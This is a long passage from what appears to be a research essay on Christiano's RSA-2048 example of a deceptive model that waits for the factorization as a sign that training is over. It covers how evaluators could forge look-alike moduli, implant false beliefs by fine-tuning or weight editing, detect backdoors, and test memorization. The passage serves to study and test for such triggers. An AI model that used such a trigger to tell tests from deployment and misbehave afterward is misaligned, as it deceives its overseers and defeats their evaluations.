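To match the last k digits of RSA-2048, the evaluator chooses p as before and solves

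p · q ≡ N (mod 10^k),

which means that pq and N leave the same remainder on division by 10^k. Since p is a prime other than 2 or 5, it has an inverse, a number that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by p. Multiplying N by this inverse and keeping the last k digits gives the last k digits of q. The earlier digits of q are still free, so the evaluator changes q in steps of 10^k until it is prime.

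In the small case, p = 9,901 ends in 01, so its inverse modulo 100 is 1 and q must end in 17, like N. The first candidate below 10,001 is 9,917, which is not prime because it equals 47 × 211. The next is 9,817, which is prime. The product 9,901 × 9,817 is 97,198,117, which ends in 17, as N does.

The evaluator can also match both ends at once, but the total stays about the same. Suppose the goal is to match the first a digits and the last b. Numbers with the right first a digits fill an interval of length 10^(617 − a), so q can vary over a range of 10^(617 − a)/p. Within that range, only one number in 10^b has the right ending. The number of candidates for q is therefore about

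10^(617 − a − b) / p.

For p near 1.6 × 10^308 and a + b = 305, there are about 6,300 candidates. The required ending rules out multiples of 2 and 5, so about one in 284 is prime, which leaves about 22 usable primes. With a + b = 306, there are about two, and with a + b = 307, the evaluator would need to try about five values of p to find one.

The evaluator can adjust 309 digits of q. Each digit matched at either end uses up one of them, and finding a prime uses up nearly three more. The evaluator could therefore match 300 digits at the start and five at the end, or 150 at the start and 155 at the end, but not 305 at each end.

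If an evaluator matches fewer digits, q can be a random prime from a much wider range, according to a 1998 remark by Lenstra that Bernstein quotes in *US patent 8218760, Joye, compressed RSA keys*. Matching 295 digits instead of 305 leaves about ten billion times as many choices of q for each p. The evaluator can easily make a new look-alike for every test, so a model can't learn from published examples to reject them.

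### Using the digits of both primes

So far, the evaluator has fixed p and adjusted only q. Adjusting both makes a longer match possible.

A 1995 method by Scott Vanstone and Robert Zuccherato could fix up to half of a modulus's bits, but Lenstra reports that Don Coppersmith found all but one of its versions insecure. In the versions that fix the leading bits, an attacker can learn enough about p from the modulus to factor it. Diehl and Joye (2009) write in *Method for calculating compressed RSA moduli*, the American version of their patent application, that neither Vanstone and Zuccherato's method nor Lenstra's can fix more than half of the bits.

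Their own method fixes up to about two thirds. It starts with two numbers p₀ and q₀ whose product already matches about half of the target, then adds a correction to each:

(p₀ + x)(q₀ + y) = p₀q₀ + (q₀x + p₀y) + xy.

The expression in brackets should cancel as much of the remaining error as possible. To find x and y, Diehl and Joye extend the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each step brings q₀x + p₀y closer to the value needed but also makes x and y larger, and their product xy adds a new error.

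The best place to stop is where the two errors are about equal. If x and y are around B, the error left in the bracketed part is roughly 10^309/B, while xy is around B². These are equal when B is about 10^103, which makes each error about 10^206. The last 206 digits are then wrong, which leaves the first 411, or two thirds, correct. If either corrected number isn't prime, the evaluator starts again from a different p₀.

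Diehl and Joye (2008), in *Method for calculating compressed RSA moduli*, the European version, used RSA-2048 as their example and generated two primes whose product has the same upper two thirds. Their purpose was to show how to compress keys, but an evaluator would need exactly this kind of modulus. Joye (2008), in *RSA Moduli with a Predetermined Portion*, also reports compression of about two thirds, with a 2,048-bit modulus typically fitting in 86 bytes instead of 256.

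An evaluator can go further still by giving up security. A key is useless if outsiders can factor it, but a look-alike only has to resemble RSA-2048. One easy way to exploit this is to choose two primes that are very close together. Write them as m − y and m + y, so that

(m − y)(m + y) = m² − y².

The evaluator takes m slightly above the square root of N and sets y to the whole number closest to the square root of m² − N. The look-alike modulus is the product of m − y and m + y. Rounding y makes this product differ from N by up to about 2y. Both factors must be prime, which happens for about one in 126,000 pairs of odd numbers this large. After searching that many values of m, y is still around 10^157, so roughly the last 158 digits of the product are wrong. The first 459 digits, about three quarters of RSA-2048, are correct.

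The search should be quick. Badziahin (2025) timed a different construction that also needs two primes at once in *Generating random factorisations of polynomial values*. Generating a product of up to 2,048 bits took 66 seconds and about 119,000 tries on average, on a single core of a desktop processor.

However, the two close primes agree in about their first 150 digits, which independently chosen primes would practically never do. A model could therefore reject them by comparing them with each other, without remembering any of RSA-2048. The evaluator could avoid the shared digits by making three times one prime nearly equal to twice the other, which takes a more complicated version of the same calculation.

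Badziahin's own method produces moduli that can be described with only a third of their bits, but it wouldn't help an evaluator imitate RSA-2048. Each modulus is a value of a fixed cubic polynomial, such as n³ + n + 1, so anyone who knows n can calculate the modulus. The method generates n and the factors at random, so the evaluator can't steer the product towards a given number.

### Digits in the middle

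A model might remember a middle piece of RSA-2048 better than either end, for example if a source file splits the number into several strings. An evaluator can also build a look-alike modulus that matches such a piece.

*On RSA Moduli with Almost Half of the Bits Prescribed* (Graham and Shparlinski, 2007) analyses a method that fixes a block just below the middle of the modulus. In decimal, the evaluator chooses p and a target for the last 309 digits of the product, copying all but the last four from RSA-2048. Solving for q modulo 10^309, as for a matched ending, gives one candidate. If the candidate isn't a prime of suitable size, the evaluator changes the last four digits of the target and solves again. The final product matches RSA-2048 in about 305 digits, starting at the 309th.

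Graham and Shparlinski prove that their algorithm finishes in a reasonable time on average when it fixes n − n^(3/4) ln n bits, where each prime has n bits. For very large n, this is nearly half of the modulus, but the formula is negative at n = 1,024, the prime size for a 2,048-bit modulus, and only becomes positive above about n = 5,500. The proof therefore does not cover RSA-2048, although the method should still work at that size if the candidates for q are prime about as often as other numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

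Diehl and Joye write that their method can also fix the trailing bits, bits at both ends, or bits scattered throughout the modulus. Their example fixes only leading bits. A few separate blocks are probably manageable, because each gap between them adds one unknown number to the equation for q, and standard methods can solve such equations with a few unknowns. Matching hundreds of single digits with gaps between them could be much harder, even when there are fewer than 305.

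| Method | Digits of RSA-2048 it can match | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Next prime (Lenstra) | about 305 | start, end or split between them |
| Block below the middle (Graham and Shparlinski) | about 305, but not proven at this size | from about the 309th digit |
| Small corrections to both primes (Diehl and Joye) | about 411 | start; elsewhere claimed but not shown |
| Two close primes | about 459 | start |

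Other methods may match more of RSA-2048. The table gives lower limits on what an evaluator can do, so a model that relies on remembering part of the number can't assume that a longer match is impossible.

### Why not just change one digit?

The most convincing look-alike would differ from RSA-2048 in a single digit. But the evaluator would have to factor it, and its closeness to RSA-2048 doesn't make that easier.

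Changing a digit generally gives a number with completely different factors. In the small case, changing the second-last digit of 99,021,917 from 1 to 2 gives 99,021,927, which is a multiple of 3. Raising any digit of RSA-2048 by one also gives a multiple of 3, because the digit sum becomes 2,739. Dividing by 3 still leaves a number with more than 600 digits to factor.

Some of these numbers will be easy to factor, but their factors will look wrong. For example, if the evaluator changes the final 7 of RSA-2048 to 6, the result is even, so it equals 2 times another 617-digit number. Because 616 of the 617 digits still match RSA-2048, a check that only compared digits would accept these factors. The model should at least require both factors to have about 309 digits, and ideally test whether they are prime.

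There is probably no one-digit variant that is the product of two 309-digit primes. Saad Eddin and Suzuki (2019), in *On the distribution of products of two primes*, use the term "RSA integers" for products pq where p < q ≤ rp for some chosen r, and give a formula for how many there are. The density of primes gives a rough estimate of how common they are near N:

ln r / (2L²), where L = ln √N ≈ 710.

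If both primes have 309 digits, r is at most about 2.52, and the estimate is a little under one in a million. For numbers that end in 7, it rises to about 2.3 in a million, because none of them are multiples of 2 or 5. RSA-2048 has about 5,500 one-digit variants, so the chance that at least one of them is such a product is about 1.3 per cent.

Changing two digits of RSA-2048 gives about 15 million variants, and around 35 of them should be products of two 309-digit primes. But the evaluator has no practical way to find them, because nobody knows a fast general method to tell whether a large number has exactly two prime factors without factoring it. Factoring one of these products is about as hard as factoring RSA-2048.

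An evaluator can build a modulus very close to RSA-2048 in size, but not in the number of matching digits. Even with the close-primes method, any match in about 158 of the digits is due to chance.

### Which models would a look-alike fool?

Consider again the model that remembers each digit with 90 per cent accuracy and counts how many digits of the product agree with its copy. For a look-alike with the first 305 digits right, the expected count is

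305 × 0.9 + 312 × 0.1 ≈ 306.

The second term counts chance agreement in the other 312 digits. The table gives the same calculation for the longer matches and a model with 30 per cent accuracy.

| Product the model compares | Agreements at 90% accuracy | Agreements at 30% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 555 | 185 |
| Look-alike with 459 digits right | 429 | 153 |
| Look-alike with 411 digits right | 390 | 144 |
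| Look-alike with 305 digits right | 306 | 123 |
| Unrelated number | 62 | 62 |

Whether a look-alike passes depends on the threshold. At 90 per cent accuracy, a threshold of 300 keeps out unrelated numbers but accepts the 305-digit look-alike about four times in five. A threshold of 500 solves this because the counts typically vary by only about 7. Even the look-alike with 459 digits right would practically never reach 500, and RSA-2048 would practically never fall below it.

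At 30 per cent accuracy, the counts are closer together and vary more, by about 10. A threshold of 170 would accept the 459-digit look-alike about 6 per cent of the time and reject RSA-2048 about 9 per cent of the time. That isn't safe, because an evaluator whose look-alike fails can try another with almost no effort, and that one may pass.

A better check would use the positions of the disagreements. If the model's errors are spread evenly, it should agree with RSA-2048 about equally often in every part of the number. With the 305-digit look-alike, agreement falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent after the 305th digit. The model could use this drop to reject the look-alike without an exact figure for its accuracy, but only if it has memorized some of both parts.

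A model that knows only the first five and last five digits has no such protection. The evaluator can match all ten and could match about 295 more. A look-alike can also match everything known by a model that can recite the first 200 digits and nothing after them. Adding the digit sum would hardly help, because it is just as easy to forge.

The position of the digits a model remembers can matter more than how many it remembers. Suppose a model knows one unbroken stretch of 150 digits, but the evaluator doesn't know which. Three look-alikes would cover every possibility if the first matched digits 1 to 305, the second 157 to 461, and the third 313 to 617, because any stretch of 150 digits lies entirely within one of these ranges. If the 150 known digits were instead scattered across the whole number, each look-alike would be built to match only about half of them.

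Suppose a model knows some digits with certainty and rejects any number that gets one of them wrong. Each known digit outside the matched part makes the model much harder to fool, because a look-alike has a one in ten chance of getting that digit right by accident. If the model knows the first 305 digits and ten later ones, a look-alike that matches only the first 305 passes about once in ten billion attempts.

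The evaluator can make up for a few such digits by generating more look-alikes. At the speed of Badziahin's program, finding the next prime would take about a fifth of a second, so a million look-alikes would take a little over two days on one processor core. That is enough to match about six extra digits by chance. Matching twenty would take about 10^20 look-alikes, far too many to generate.

This protection depends on the evaluator not knowing which digits the model has memorized. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities might be able to find out. The look-alike can then match those digits instead of using some of its 305 matching digits on ones the model hasn't memorized. For instance, the three lines that a model trained only on Wikipedia's layout might recognize in the unbroken number contain 228 digits, well under 305, so one look-alike could probably match them all.

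An evaluator can't use a look-alike modulus to fool a model that has memorized nearly all of RSA-2048, because too many digits would have to match. Even if the look-alike has 459 correct digits, a model that has memorized the number perfectly can't predict the other 158 or so, which adds at least 525 bits of surprisal. If the check is strict and the model's copy is perfect, the evaluator's only remaining option is to change that copy.

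## Can an evaluator change the number that a model remembers?

An evaluator who can't factor RSA-2048 could try to make a model remember a look-alike modulus under that name. The model's behavior would then depend on seeing factors that the evaluator already has. The evaluator could change the training data before the model is trained, train a finished model further, or edit its weights.

### Replacing the number in the training data

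A developer could search the training data for RSA-2048, replace every copy with the look-alike, and train the model as usual. The model would learn the look-alike just as it would have learned the real number. If no copy of the real number remained, the model would have nothing to compare the look-alike with.

The editing is easy once the developer has found the copies. RSA-2048 and the look-alike both have 617 digits, so a program can replace one with the other digit by digit without moving any line breaks or quotation marks. The evaluator can also choose a look-alike that needs few other changes. If the look-alike has the same first 300 digits and last five digits, catalogue entries that show only the start and end of RSA-2048 are still correct. The evaluator can match the digit sum as well.

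Other traces of RSA-2048 have to be changed separately. Roughly the second half of the hexadecimal version changes, and a search for decimal digits won't find that version or the lists of bytes that programs may use to store the number. Hashes and other results calculated from the real number won't match the look-alike. For example, if an accumulator library includes a test with a stored answer, a model that reran the test with the look-alike would get a different answer, so the developer would have to recalculate the stored one.

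Copies that the search misses could reveal the swap. Suppose it misses 10 out of 60. Both versions begin with the same 300 digits, so a model that had learned the proportions in its data would continue with the real digits about one time in six. In five random recitations, the real second half would appear at least once about 60 per cent of the time. If all the missed copies were in source code, the model might give the look-alike when asked for Wikipedia's layout and the real number when asked for a line of C++.

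Only the developer can delete real copies from the training data. An outside evaluator could at most publish false ones and hope that developers collect them. Earlier research on planted documents assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has criticized this assumption as unrealistic because larger models train on more data. The percentage also matters less for a swap than the ratio of false copies to real ones, because the two give the model different continuations of the same 300 digits.

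### Teaching the look-alike to a finished model

Retraining a large model to change one number would be very expensive. A cheaper method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of documents that present a false claim as true, and researchers train the target model on them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true and had a model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that Llama wouldn't constantly bring up the fact.

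Slocum and colleagues then tested how deeply the model believed each implanted fact. For example, after training it to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven. They also told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Most of the implanted facts survived these tests, although claims that contradicted basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were fragile. When challenged, the model often abandoned facts that they had only stated in the prompt.

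Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which is encouraging for a swap. If each document contained the look-alike once, it would appear thousands of times in the new training data, compared with perhaps a few dozen copies of the real number in the original training data.

A long number differs from these facts in ways that could help or hurt. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions but made it much better at applying a fact elsewhere. Checking factors requires only the digits, so variety may matter little. Consistency between documents matters more than realism, so all 617 digits must be the same in every document. Language models can make mistakes when they copy long data, so a program should insert the digits.

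Slocum and colleagues could also predict fairly well how well an implant would work from the probability that the model gave the false claim beforehand. This suggests that an implant would be difficult in a model that has memorized RSA-2048 well, because the first wrong group of digits may have a probability of only about 1 in 100,000. A model with no memory of the second half would give the look-alike's digits about the same probability as the real ones, but the evaluator could fool that model without implanting anything.

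Implanting a new look-alike for every test would mean training the model again each time. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact in a marked section of the prompt before each document. Afterwards, they put facts there that the model had never seen in training. The rate at which it acted on such a fact as its own knowledge, in answers to simple questions, rose with the number of training facts:

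| Training facts | Belief in new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

In principle, an evaluator could put a different look-alike in the marked section for every test. But the facts Sutradhar and Roger used were short claims, not 617-digit numbers. Also, the models they trained on a single fact, with 10,000 documents each, defended it better when a user pushed back than the model trained on many facts did. The single-fact models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, though, while the model trained on many facts mostly kept that skill.

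An implanted fact may also look different inside the model. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple classifier on the model's activations. They always tested the classifier on a subject left out of its training. It identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's original training. A look-alike might be similarly hard to identify, because nothing about its digits is implausible.

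*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. A researcher with both versions of the model can find these traces by comparing activations before and after the training, but the model has no access to its earlier version. It may still reveal an implanted belief in conversation. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted one, apparently because the synthetic documents contained so many words expressing surprise.

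A model can also repeat an implanted claim without changing its behaviour as the evaluator hopes. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent a model trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking) from becoming badly behaved in other ways. The attempt used about 56,000 synthetic documents to present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. By analogy, a model might recite the look-alike when asked for RSA-2048 and still use the real number to check factors.

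### Editing the weights

Researchers have also tried to change single facts by calculating new weights directly. ROME, a method from 2022, treats one layer of a language model as a lookup table. When the model reads "The capital of France is", the layer receives a list of numbers k that represents France and returns a list v that leads to "Paris". To change the answer to "Rome", the method finds a list v* that leads to "Rome" and replaces the layer's weights W with

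W + (v* − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying the new weights by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarizes the layer's usual inputs, and including it keeps the effect on other facts small. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

Both methods suit facts with short answers, but the look-alike that matches RSA-2048 at both ends differs from it in about 104 groups of three digits. An evaluator might try one edit per group, using the preceding digits as the lookup input. These inputs could be so similar, though, that changing the output for one would also affect the outputs for the others. Wikipedia's line breaks change the groups, so the evaluator might need a second set of edits for that version.

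Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a more recent method of this kind, by breaking each false story into single-sentence claims. It performed badly in nearly all their tests, and adding more rewordings of each claim didn't reliably help. The edits worked best when the subject and answer were as few tokens as possible, which suggests they would work poorly for a 617-digit answer. But AlphaEdit often failed because the edited claims didn't combine into a coherent story, a problem that wouldn't arise with a single number.

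There may be no single place in the model where an evaluator could edit the number. Huang and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter model, only one of which had memorized certain passages. They gave both versions the same prompt and copied internal states from the one that had memorized the passages into the other. A copied state could make the other version produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but practically never four. More than half of the copied states that produced a memorized token still did so when the next step of the calculation used the weights of the version that hadn't memorized the passages. Much of what a model uses to recite a passage is therefore also used for ordinary language, and altering it could damage the model.

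### Does the real number disappear?

Teaching a model the look-alike may leave most of its memory of the real number intact. Learning to continue the shared 300 digits with the look-alike's next group weakens the model's memory of the real group at that point. But every later group of the look-alike follows digits that don't occur in RSA-2048, so the new documents never train the model to predict anything different after the real digits. If the model is later given the real number, it may predict only the group starting at the 301st digit poorly and the rest well.

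Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, give a formula for how new training affects an old memory. After one small training step on new data B, the model's loss on old data A changes by approximately

−η · (gradient of the loss on A) · (gradient of the loss on B),

where η is the learning rate and each gradient is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the loss on A goes up, and the model begins to forget A. At the 301st digit, they must oppose each other, because the old and new data demand different tokens after the same text. Further on, they needn't.

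Unrelated training can also make a model forget arbitrary strings. Chen and colleagues trained models to recall 2,000 random pairs of eight-character strings perfectly, then trained them on something else.

| Later training | Random strings still recalled |
|---|---|
| More random pairs | 0.5% |
| Four sets of new facts (average) | 13.5% |
| Five sets of code, mathematics or chat (average) | 38.9% |
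| New facts, with other text mixed into both stages | 53.2% |

The text in the last row was random words in the first stage and general text in the second. These results suggest that fine-tuning on the look-alike might weaken the model's memory of the entire real number, but also that the next round of training could erase a newly learned look-alike. RSA-2048 contains more than 40 times as much information as one of the eight-character strings, so it may behave differently.

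A model may also keep a string that it can no longer recall. When Chen and colleagues mixed a tenth of the original facts into later training on code, mathematics or chat, average recall of all the original facts rose from 40.1 to 83.9 per cent. They infer that many of the facts had stayed in the weights but were inaccessible. Alternatively, the repeated facts may have prevented some of the forgetting, because they appeared throughout the later training.

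Deliberate removal has similar problems. Huang and colleagues tried three methods to make a small model forget 50-token passages. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse to make a passage less likely, sparse fine-tuning changes only some of the weights, and neuron pruning switches off selected units. The table shows how many of the 50 tokens the model could still produce, on average, with the original prompt and with the best of many altered prompts.

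| Method | Original prompt | Prompt shifted along the text | Prompt with similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, the altered prompts raised the share of passages the model reproduced in full from 22 to 56 per cent. Pruning removed more, but the model then often produced repetitive text. After similar treatment, a model that failed to recite RSA-2048 from the beginning might still continue it from the 400th digit.

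None of these studies replaced a memorized string of hundreds of digits with another, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried. The evidence makes it plausible that a model could learn a look-alike number from thousands of documents, but gives less reason to expect that this would erase the real one.

### From a description to an input

A successful swap would let a tester do more than describe the trigger. Without one, the tester can offer only one of Christiano's pseudo-inputs, such as "a text that contains two large numbers whose product is RSA-2048".

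Christiano would not allow a description of the failure itself, such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", because a model could hardly be safe under a description that assumes it is unsafe.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns the idea into a penalty that developers could use in training. For a description α, the penalty is

P(an input in use fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α).

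The adversary looks for the description that makes this product largest. If one input in a million contained the factors, and the model always misbehaved on those inputs, the product would be one in a million. The product cannot exceed the model's true rate of misbehaviour, and it equals that rate if every case of misbehaviour fits the description.

The second probability is harder to estimate. Nobody can write the input needed to test the model, so an overseer has to work out from the model's internals what it would do. Hubinger assigns this task to a strengthened version of the model. The task depends on techniques for understanding neural networks that are still immature.

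A look-alike would let the evaluator run the experiment instead. After the swap, the evaluator could write out two numbers whose product is what the model remembers as RSA-2048, show them to the model many times in different settings, and count how often it misbehaves.

How much the evaluator learns about the original model depends on how similar the altered model is to it. If an edit changed only the number, the altered model's response to the look-alike's factors would be a good guide to the original's response to the real ones. But fine-tuning also changes other things, such as the sense of what is real that Sutradhar and Roger measured, and might weaken the trigger. A model trained from scratch on altered data is a different model and may never develop the trigger. A developer can avoid this problem by releasing the altered model, because the evaluator is then testing the model that people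 use.

Misbehaviour in the test would be strong evidence of a trigger. Good behaviour could mean that there is no trigger, that the swap failed, or that the check still uses a surviving copy of the real number. If the developers penalize misbehaviour they find, the model might become safer or might only learn to ignore this particular number.

The possibility of a swap also makes the factors weaker evidence that training is over. In the original thought experiment, if the factors multiply to the remembered number, somebody has factored RSA-2048. Once evaluators can plant numbers, a match could also mean that the memory is false. If the two explanations seem equally likely to the model, a match gives it very little evidence about whether it is in a test.

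Some researchers argue that if a model knows its developers plant false facts during training, it has less reason to believe them when they tell the truth, for instance when they offer it an agreement. Supporters of the method reply that developers could tell released models that they have used it, without revealing which facts are false.

### Hidden copies and other puzzles

A model might store RSA-2048 in a form that nobody can find or edit. It could store only a hash of the number, or its weights could combine the number with the rest of the check so thoroughly that no part of the weights corresponds to the digits.

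Cryptography offers some support for this reply. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, compares models that wait for a trigger with models that have been backdoored. A backdoor is a hidden change, planted by an attacker, that alters a model's behaviour on certain inputs. Earlier work had shown that an attacker can plant one that no efficient test can find, even one with full access to the weights.

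ARC asks whether a defender could at least notice the trigger when the model receives it. In its formal game, the defender gets either a normal model with a random input or a backdoored model with its trigger, and must decide which. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the two models disagree rarely enough on ordinary inputs. One strategy is to train several new models on the suspect model's answers, then check whether their majority vote on the given input differs from the suspect model's answer. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect noticeably better than by guessing.

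These are worst-case results. ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as its construction, but notes that people can't read most of what is inside a trained network anyway. It also suggests getting around the problem by using information about how the model was trained. In its construction, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily spot the backdoor.

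Replacing the number in the training data uses the training process in a similar way. The evaluator doesn't have to find the number in the weights, because training scrambles the look-alike however it would have scrambled RSA-2048. Obfuscation is therefore a much stronger objection to editing the weights than to replacing the number in the data.

More broadly, Christiano's example concerns what is possible in principle. If an evaluator defeated one trigger, a model could still use any other condition that is easier to check than to bring about.

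Some of those conditions contain no long number to replace. A model could wait for a text whose SHA-512 hash (a longer relative of SHA-256) is all zeros. That condition fits in one sentence, and an evaluator could hardly plant a false version of it. But such a text would probably never turn up in ordinary use either, so the model would go on behaving well. A model could also wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which might turn up one day. The evaluator would then have to write a false proof good enough to convince the model. A condition based on RSA-2048 is unusual because it depends on 617 digits that a model can only have learned from somebody else.

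Finally, a model may learn the real number after the swap. As long as it remembers only the look-alike, it will reject the published factors of RSA-2048 and stay harmless. But a report of the factorization may well print the real number, a search tool could find it, and later training data will contain it unless the developer keeps replacing it. The model would then remember two numbers called RSA-2048, and the published factors would match only the real one.

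## How could one test whether a given model knows the number?

A researcher could ask a model to recite RSA-2048, to continue it from different points, and to pick it out from similar numbers. This test is a proposal, and the closest published study used much shorter numbers. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) asked commercial models, without search or other tools, how far the US stock market beat a risk-free investment in particular months. Claude Opus 4.7 came within a quarter of a percentage point of the correct figure in 60 per cent of its answers, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12 per cent.

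### Reciting, continuing and choosing

In the first part, the researcher turns off search and all other tools, starts a new conversation for each question and asks for the number in many different ways. One prompt could ask for RSA-2048 in full, another for the number that carried the $200,000 prize, and a third could be an unfinished line of code. Some should ask for lines of 76 digits, as on Wikipedia, and others for an unbroken string. The prompts should vary because a model may recite far more digits after one than after another, as GPT-2 did with pi.

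In the second part, the researcher supplies a piece of the number, say 30 digits, and asks for the digits that follow. Repeating this from different points in the number shows which stretches the model has stored, even if it makes an early mistake when reciting from the beginning. Some prompts should include every digit up to the point where the model is to continue, since models often recall more after a longer prompt. The researcher should score only digits that weren't in the prompt.

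The third part tests recognition. The wrong options are RSA-617, a random modulus, a copy of RSA-2048 with one digit changed, and two look-alikes, one matching the first 305 digits of RSA-2048 and the other the last 305. If the researcher showed all six numbers at once, a model choosing at random would be right one time in six, but a model could do much better by comparing the options, without remembering any of them. Only RSA-2048 and the altered copy share about half their digits with each look-alike. At the changed position, one of the look-alikes will nearly always agree with RSA-2048 and not with the copy, so the model could tell the two apart.

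Showing the numbers in pairs, with RSA-2048 always one of the two, avoids this problem.

| Wrong option | What the model needs to remember |
|---|---|
| Random modulus | A small part of RSA-2048 |
| RSA-617 | Which of two well-known numbers has which name |
| Look-alike with the first 305 digits | Something from the second half |
| Look-alike with the last 305 digits | Something from the first half |
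| Copy with one digit changed | That particular digit |

Each pair should appear in both orders, because models can favour the first or second answer. The wrong options, except RSA-617, should be new for each question. None should be a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, because a model could reject those by arithmetic. As a control, the researcher can repeat the test with an unrelated modulus in place of RSA-2048. If the model also picks the substitute more than half the time, something other than memory is affecting its choices.

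A model that guesses on 100 pairs gets 59 or more right less than 5 per cent of the time. With five kinds of wrong option, it has five chances at a lucky score, so a threshold of 63 is safer.

The researcher should record where each recitation first goes wrong, the share of recitations that are perfect, and the share of digits that are right after alignment. Unrelated strings can align in about half their digits, so the researcher also needs to align each answer with random numbers for comparison. Aligning it with RSA-617 would show whether the model has recited that challenge number instead.

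### Why 300 trials?

A single perfect recitation would show that the model has stored RSA-2048, because no model would get all 617 digits right by luck. One recitation wouldn't show how reliably the model can recall the number, which matters for the strict check.

Repeating the question doesn't help if the model decodes greedily, because 300 identical answers provide no more evidence than one. (Small numerical differences between computers occasionally change an answer, but that doesn't make the runs independent.)

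A greedy run can also miss a string that the model has stored. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The model continued a passage correctly for 36 tokens but then ranked the right token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and never returned to the passage. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole continuation.

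The researcher should sample the model's answers at random, with the settings that people use in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result.

Suppose the model recites RSA-2048 perfectly in all of n independent trials. If its true error rate is π, the chance of this is (1 − π)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on π is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for medical trials in which nothing has gone wrong:

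upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n),

where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence.

| Flawless trials | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons estimate the upper limit on a complication's rate as about 3/n after n operations without it. By the same rule, a researcher needs 300 recitations without a mistake to put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the share of recitations that contain any mistake. If one recitation contains an error, the researcher needs 473 in total to reach the same limit. If errors in different digits are independent, a rate of 1 per cent means about one wrong digit in 60,000.

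The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here. If a model recites the number perfectly in a share s of n trials, the margin is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero whenever s is 1, even after only three trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such methods when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

Thirty wordings with ten samples each wouldn't be 300 independent trials either, because a wording that fails once is likely to fail again. Miller addresses this by calculating the error margin from groups of related questions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the margin three times as wide. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one group for the same reason.

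The 1 per cent applies only to a single prompt if all 299 samples come from that prompt. To make it apply to a large pool of wordings instead, the researcher can draw 299 wordings from the pool at random and sample the model once with each. Neither test measures how well the model recalls other long numbers.

A researcher who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need to sample. Multiplying the probabilities of RSA-2048's 206 tokens, each given the prompt and the correct digits before it, gives the exact chance that the model will recite the whole number after that prompt. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results agreed.

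Token probabilities can also reveal numbers that a model has memorized but fails to recite. Kotawala trained a small model on invented monthly figures, then asked it for the figures for 30 months. In the most striking run, the model had seen each figure five times per pass through the data. It wrote the right figure for only 5 months, but gave the right figure the highest probability among several candidates for 29. Failed recitations alone therefore don't show that a model doesn't know RSA-2048.

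### Testing with numbers that people have factored

Nobody can show a model the real factors of RSA-2048, but a researcher can now run the complete check on shorter challenge numbers. RSA-260, RSA-270 and RSA-896 had been public for decades when people factored them in late 2026. A model trained only on data from before September 2026 may have memorized these numbers but can't have memorized their factors. RSA-250 and the smaller factored numbers are less suitable, because a model may have learned their factors from the same pages as the numbers and could recognize the factors without multiplying.

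RSA-270 and RSA-896 are especially useful together because both have 270 digits. The researcher can test four combinations by showing the model the factors of either number under either name. A model that knows both numbers should accept the two correct combinations and reject the other two, while one that reacts to any familiar 270-digit product would accept all four. Nobody can yet run the equivalent test with RSA-2048 and RSA-617.

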